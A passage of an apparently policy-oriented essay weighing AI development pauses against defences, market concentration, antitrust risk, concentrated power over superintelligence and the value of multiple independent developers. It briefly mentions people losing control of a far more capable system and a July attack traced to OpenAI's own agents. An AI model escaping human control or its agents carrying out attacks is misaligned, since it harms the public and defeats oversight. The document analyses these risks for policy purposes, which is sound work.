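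Scher and colleagues object that defence will not always keep up, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. This is a strong objection to relying on defences alone, but a weaker one to combining them with other measures, since every month of delay in the spread of a dangerous ability gives defenders another month to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn consider it uncertain whether AI gives unskilled people the means to make biological weapons.

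Defences help least when people lose control of a system far more capable than the defenders. A frontier developer's failure could then matter more than all the others' failures, and no amount of software repair would make up for it.

### The costs of having fewer actors

Any rule that freezes companies' current positions favours the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research group backed by the United Arab Emirates, puts his institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". Both men work for competitors of the leaders, but their point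 holds regardless. Exempting small companies through thresholds reduces their cost of complying but doesn't help a company that the rules keep from catching up.

Coordination also carries legal risk. In September 2026 four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would delay improvements to subscriptions the consumers paid for. Felstead had warned a year earlier that even a small risk of such cases could deter companies from working together on safety. A joint pause would restrict what all the companies sell, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, whereas sharing accident reports or testing one another's models leaves each company free to compete. Felstead recommends legal protection for specified kinds of cooperation and clearer guidance from regulators.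 If the government imposed a limit, the companies would have no private agreement to defend.

Concentrated power may be the greatest drawback. Scher and colleagues estimate that under present conditions perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. They argue that their agreement would be safer because it would delay superintelligence until better institutions existed. Yet it would give governments new powers to track chips, monitor data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. These are easier to demand of the United States than of China, whose government would control half of the founding council.

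Fewer developers would also mean fewer people able to notice a mistake. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of spotting a flaw common to all their models. A single developer would miss it 20% of the time, and three developers would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but all three would notice it only 51% of the time. Having more developers therefore helps if one warning is enough to protect everybody, but is a disadvantage if every developer has to act on it. The outcome depends on whether a developer that notices a danger can get the others to respond, through a regulator or a reporting system.

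Independent observers have already proved useful. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. A single international project or a two-company industry would lose some of that scrutiny. Either would also be more likely to train all its models in the same way, on the same hardware, and with the same mistaken belief about what was safe.
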